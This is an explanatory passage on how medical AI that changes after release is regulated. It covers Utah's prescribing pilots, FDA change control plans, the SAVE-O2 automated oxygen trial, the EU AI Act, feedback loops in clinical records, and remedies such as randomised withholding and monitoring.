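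Within a year of the Doctronic agreement, Utah had also approved pilots for psychiatric renewals, new acne prescriptions and pelvic floor therapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another refill service, August AI, that also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Each pilot has its own agreement and review, and the state now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. These safeguards make the expansion more careful than the kind Mello describes, although no pilot has yet shown that patients do better.

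The state has started writing permanent rules before the staged reviews are finished. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the AI policy office published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the AI's specific output for that patient before the patient received it. Doctronic's first phase could meet that definition, but the later phases of both pilots could not, because the patient may already be taking the drug by the time a doctor looks at the prescription, if one ever does.

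## Changing a medical AI after release: rules in the United States and the European Union

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law. If a prescribing program counts as a medical device, its developer must also follow FDA rules and may need new permission from the agency before changing the software. This is one reason developers release most medical AI as frozen models.

### What freezing buys and what it costs

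With a frozen model, patients get the same system that researchers tested. When it makes a mistake, engineers can usually rerun it on the same data and look for the cause.

Evidence also builds up while a program stays the same. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a program on 400 patients a week. After a year, or about 20,800 cases, without a serious error, the rule of three suggests that the true error rate is probably no higher than 1 in 7,000. If the program changed every week, each version would have been used on only 400 patients, and its error rate could be as high as 1 in 133. The record of earlier versions would be reassuring only to the extent that the new version resembled them.

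Freezing a model lets it become outdated. The AI Clinician learned from intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012, so a frozen copy would keep recommending doses based on the patients and treatment practices of those years. Equipment changes can also cause errors, even if patients and treatments stay the same. If a laboratory buys a machine that gives slightly higher readings than the old one, the model may start to mistake healthy patients for sick ones.

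### A plan for changes, approved with the device

A US manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is slow for a company that wants to retrain its software every few months. Since December 2022, the FDA has had legal authority to approve such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

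The current advice on writing a plan is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

An earlier version with the same title, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says that the plan's protocol has to cover data, retraining, testing and release, and set the pass marks in advance. The test patients must not have been in the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

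Patient monitoring software is one of the guidance's six example devices. An invented case shows how a plan for such software could work. Suppose a program in intensive care sounds an alarm when a patient starts to deteriorate. It catches 90% of deteriorations but gives four false alarms per patient per day, and staff who hear too many alarms start to ignore them. The company wants to retrain the program on data from more hospitals.

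In the description of changes, the company would state that the program will keep using the same measurements, and that false alarms should fall below three a day while the program still catches at least 85% of deteriorations. The protocol might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that catch rate to be above 85%. An update that catches 180 of 200 deteriorations would just pass, because its interval starts at about 85.1%. One that catches 90 of 100 would fail despite having the same catch rate, because its interval starts at about 83%. The protocol should therefore also fix the number of test cases, or the company could keep adding cases until the update passed.

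In the impact assessment, the company would have to address the risk that a program with fewer alarms may miss more real emergencies. An increase in missed emergencies among a small group of patients could go unnoticed in the overall figure, so the company would also report results by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of illness.

The retrained program might turn out to predict deterioration before it begins. That could be more valuable than fewer false alarms, but the plan didn't include it, so the company would probably have to apply again.

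It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. If each update only had to come within 2 percentage points of the version before it, five updates could lower the catch rate from 90% to 80% without any of them failing. US law prevents a similar drift between products. Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, the company must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

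### When the manufacturer has to apply again

The table summarises the rules that FDA set out in 2024.

| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| In the plan, and made according to the protocol | Document it and release it |
| In the plan, but not made according to the protocol | Very probably apply again before release |
| Outside the plan, and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Apply again |
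| Outside the plan, with no such effect | Document it |
| A change to the plan itself | Get the revised plan authorised |

For the highest-risk devices, any change that affects safety or effectiveness counts, whether or not the effect is significant.

Although the guidance isn't binding, a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA approves it. If it departs from the plan, the device is generally considered legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or go to court to stop its sale. Deciding not to make a planned change doesn't violate the plan.

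The FDA wants users to be able to find out that a device may change. The label should say that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and public documents should summarise the planned changes and the tests. Companies can leave out trade secrets, though, so a hospital may know that its monitor has changed but not have enough information to judge the change.

### Software that updates itself

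The FDA guidance also covers automatic updates to a model, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". These updates must still follow the approved plan, so software that updates itself without human review would have to test each update itself and reject any that fails.

Frequent updates make those tests less reliable. Suppose the test wrongly passes one in 20 updates that aren't good enough. A company that tested one bad update a year would release one every 20 years on average, while software that tested one every week would release two or three a year. If it tested every update on the same patients, it would also gradually select versions that happened to suit those patients.

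It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that learns continuously in use. The guidance shows only that a company could apply for authorisation of one. Oralytics learned in use, but in a research trial of tooth-brushing prompts. Some devices appear to learn but only adjust to the patient, such as the one in a recent trial of automated oxygen.

### Oxygen that adjusts to the patient

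Hospital staff usually adjust a patient's oxygen by hand, every hour or two in intensive care and every four to eight hours on an ordinary ward. The O2matic PRO100 adjusts it continuously, using a finger sensor that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* presents a randomised trial of the device in 300 patients at four US hospitals. The "AI" in the trial's name, SAVE-O2 AI, comes from "Autonomous Oxygen Titration Intervention", not "artificial intelligence".

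Patients on the device spent 85% of the time in the target range of 90–96%, compared with 63% for patients whose oxygen was adjusted by hand. After adjustment, the difference was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 25), or about five hours a day. Most of the difference came from avoiding too much oxygen. Time above the range fell by more than four hours a day, and time below 88%, which is more obviously dangerous, fell by about 19 minutes.

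The available descriptions of the device suggest that its rule is fixed. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, says that the device sets the flow from the average saturation over the last 15 seconds. *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance*, an earlier trial with a target of 90–94%, reports that the device adjusted the flow every second, raising it when saturation fell below 90% and lowering it when saturation rose above 91%.

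Staff choose the settings. The manufacturer's user manual (O2matic, 2022) lists a standard profile for chronic lung disease with a target of 88–92%, a maximum of 6 litres a minute and a slow response. The walking profile has a maximum of 15 litres and a fast response. None of these sources describes the device learning from its results or explicitly rules that out.

Two patients can therefore get very different amounts of oxygen from the same rule, but the rule changes between versions. According to NICE, the company releases a software update every year and uses customer feedback to improve the algorithm. The company does the learning, and the model stays fixed between updates.

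The trial also shows that a device can follow its rule correctly and still do the wrong thing. Critical Care Reviews' *SAVE-O2 AI* (2026) reports that a poor sensor signal led the device to raise one sleeping patient's oxygen to 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. Every patient also wore an independent hospital sensor. Time in range improved by 28 percentage points according to the device's sensor, but by only 14 according to the hospital's. The hospital's figure is probably fairer, because the device adjusts oxygen to keep its own sensor's reading on target, even when that reading is wrong.

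Nobody has yet shown that patients do better on the device. In the trial, respiratory failure occurred in 14 of 152 patients on the device and 11 of 148 on usual care. Four patients on the device and five on usual care died. The trial was too small to detect a difference in either outcome. It recorded no serious adverse events related to the device, but with 152 patients, that is consistent with a true rate of up to 2%.

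*CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), a university press release, says that the system reduced clinicians' workload. Staff made fewer manual adjustments, but the trial didn't measure their time. The FDA had not cleared the device for sale but allowed the trial under an exemption for experimental devices.

### What the European Union requires

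The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also lets developers plan changes in advance. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change to a system that keeps learning after release doesn't count as substantial if the developer planned it and documented it for the first assessment.

Article 15 addresses feedback loops, a problem specific to such systems, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later uses. Developers must eliminate the risk of these loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any that remain.

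None of this applies to medical devices yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the high-risk obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, the obligations will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for these products, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

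The rules for devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a proposal from December 2025 that would make medical device law the main framework for these products. Medical device law already applies to them, so they remain regulated during the delay.

Article 15 may also miss the common case of a company that sells a frozen model and retrains it once a year on hospital records. This retraining can create the same feedback loop, but the article covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, so it is less clear that it applies here.

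### How following the advice spoils the records

The loop can arise even when the system works well. For example, the patient monitor might sound an alarm for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff respond quickly and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations, the records will contain 10 deteriorations and 90 apparent false alarms, although only 60 of the alarms were false.

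If the company retrains the program on these records to reduce false alarms, it will teach the program to stay silent for some of the 30 patients whom the alarm saved. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because if the test data come from other hospitals that use the monitor, successful alarms will look false there too. The update could then pass every requirement in an approved change plan.

Treatment advice has a related problem, because exploiting the option that looks best leaves fewer patients from whom to learn about the others. Suppose hospitals treat 1,000 patients with septic shock a year, 20% of them die, and half get a second drug early while the other half get it late. A difference in death rates of about 5 percentage points would be twice its standard error. If a system recommends starting early and 95% of patients get the drug early, the difference would have to be about 12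 points to be twice its standard error. At 99%, it would have to be about 25 points.

The few remaining patients also make a poor comparison group, because their doctors had a reason to override the advice. If a new antibiotic later made it better to start the drug late, the hospitals would have almost no way to discover this from their own records.

Zhao describes a version of this that affects fairness. If a system gives one group of patients less care, that group may appear to benefit less in the records, which then seems to justify giving the group even less care.

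### Keeping the evidence usable

One remedy is to give a random share of patients standard care without the system's advice. In the septic shock example, if a random 10% of patients started the drug late, a difference of about 8 points would be detectable after one year, and a difference of about 4 points after five years. The two groups would be comparable because chance decides who starts late.

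Withholding an alarm at random is exploration, so it is acceptable only when both giving and withholding the alarm are acceptable. A hospital can't silence the alarm for patients who are plainly deteriorating. If an ethics board agrees, it could withhold the alarm at random in borderline cases, where nobody knows whether an alarm helps. A company could also release an update to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals first and compare them with the rest. Patients would lose little, since few companies can update every hospital on the same day anyway.

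Monitoring catches problems that nobody planned to study. Zhao recommends tracking how often the system chooses each action, how different groups of patients fare, how often staff override the advice and whether the quality of the data changes. A change in the system's choice of actions is usually the earliest warning. If a program normally sounds an alarm for 40 of 400 patients a week, a jump to 60 is more than three standard deviations above normal and stands out within a week. A rise in the death rate from 5% to 6% would take about 11 weeks to stand out as clearly.

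Overrides are harder to interpret, because staff may override a system less often when it has improved or when they have stopped checking it. The oxygen trial is also a reason to monitor outcomes with an instrument that the system doesn't control.

When monitoring finds a fault, the company can roll back to the last version that worked. This is quick if engineers have kept that version ready to run, but it doesn't undo any harm to patients, and the old version may be out of date. The records from the faulty period also remain in the database. Hospitals need to log which version gave each piece of advice and whether staff saw and followed it, or later developers won't know which records to correct or leave out.

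Developers can then retrain offline, test the result and release it as a new frozen model. This is slower than learning continuously, but developers can catch a bad update in testing before it reaches a patient. Retraining still depends on having the right records. The company that makes the monitor could safely learn which borderline alarms were false only from the records of patients whose alarms the hospital had withheld at random, and it might need several years to collect enough of those records.
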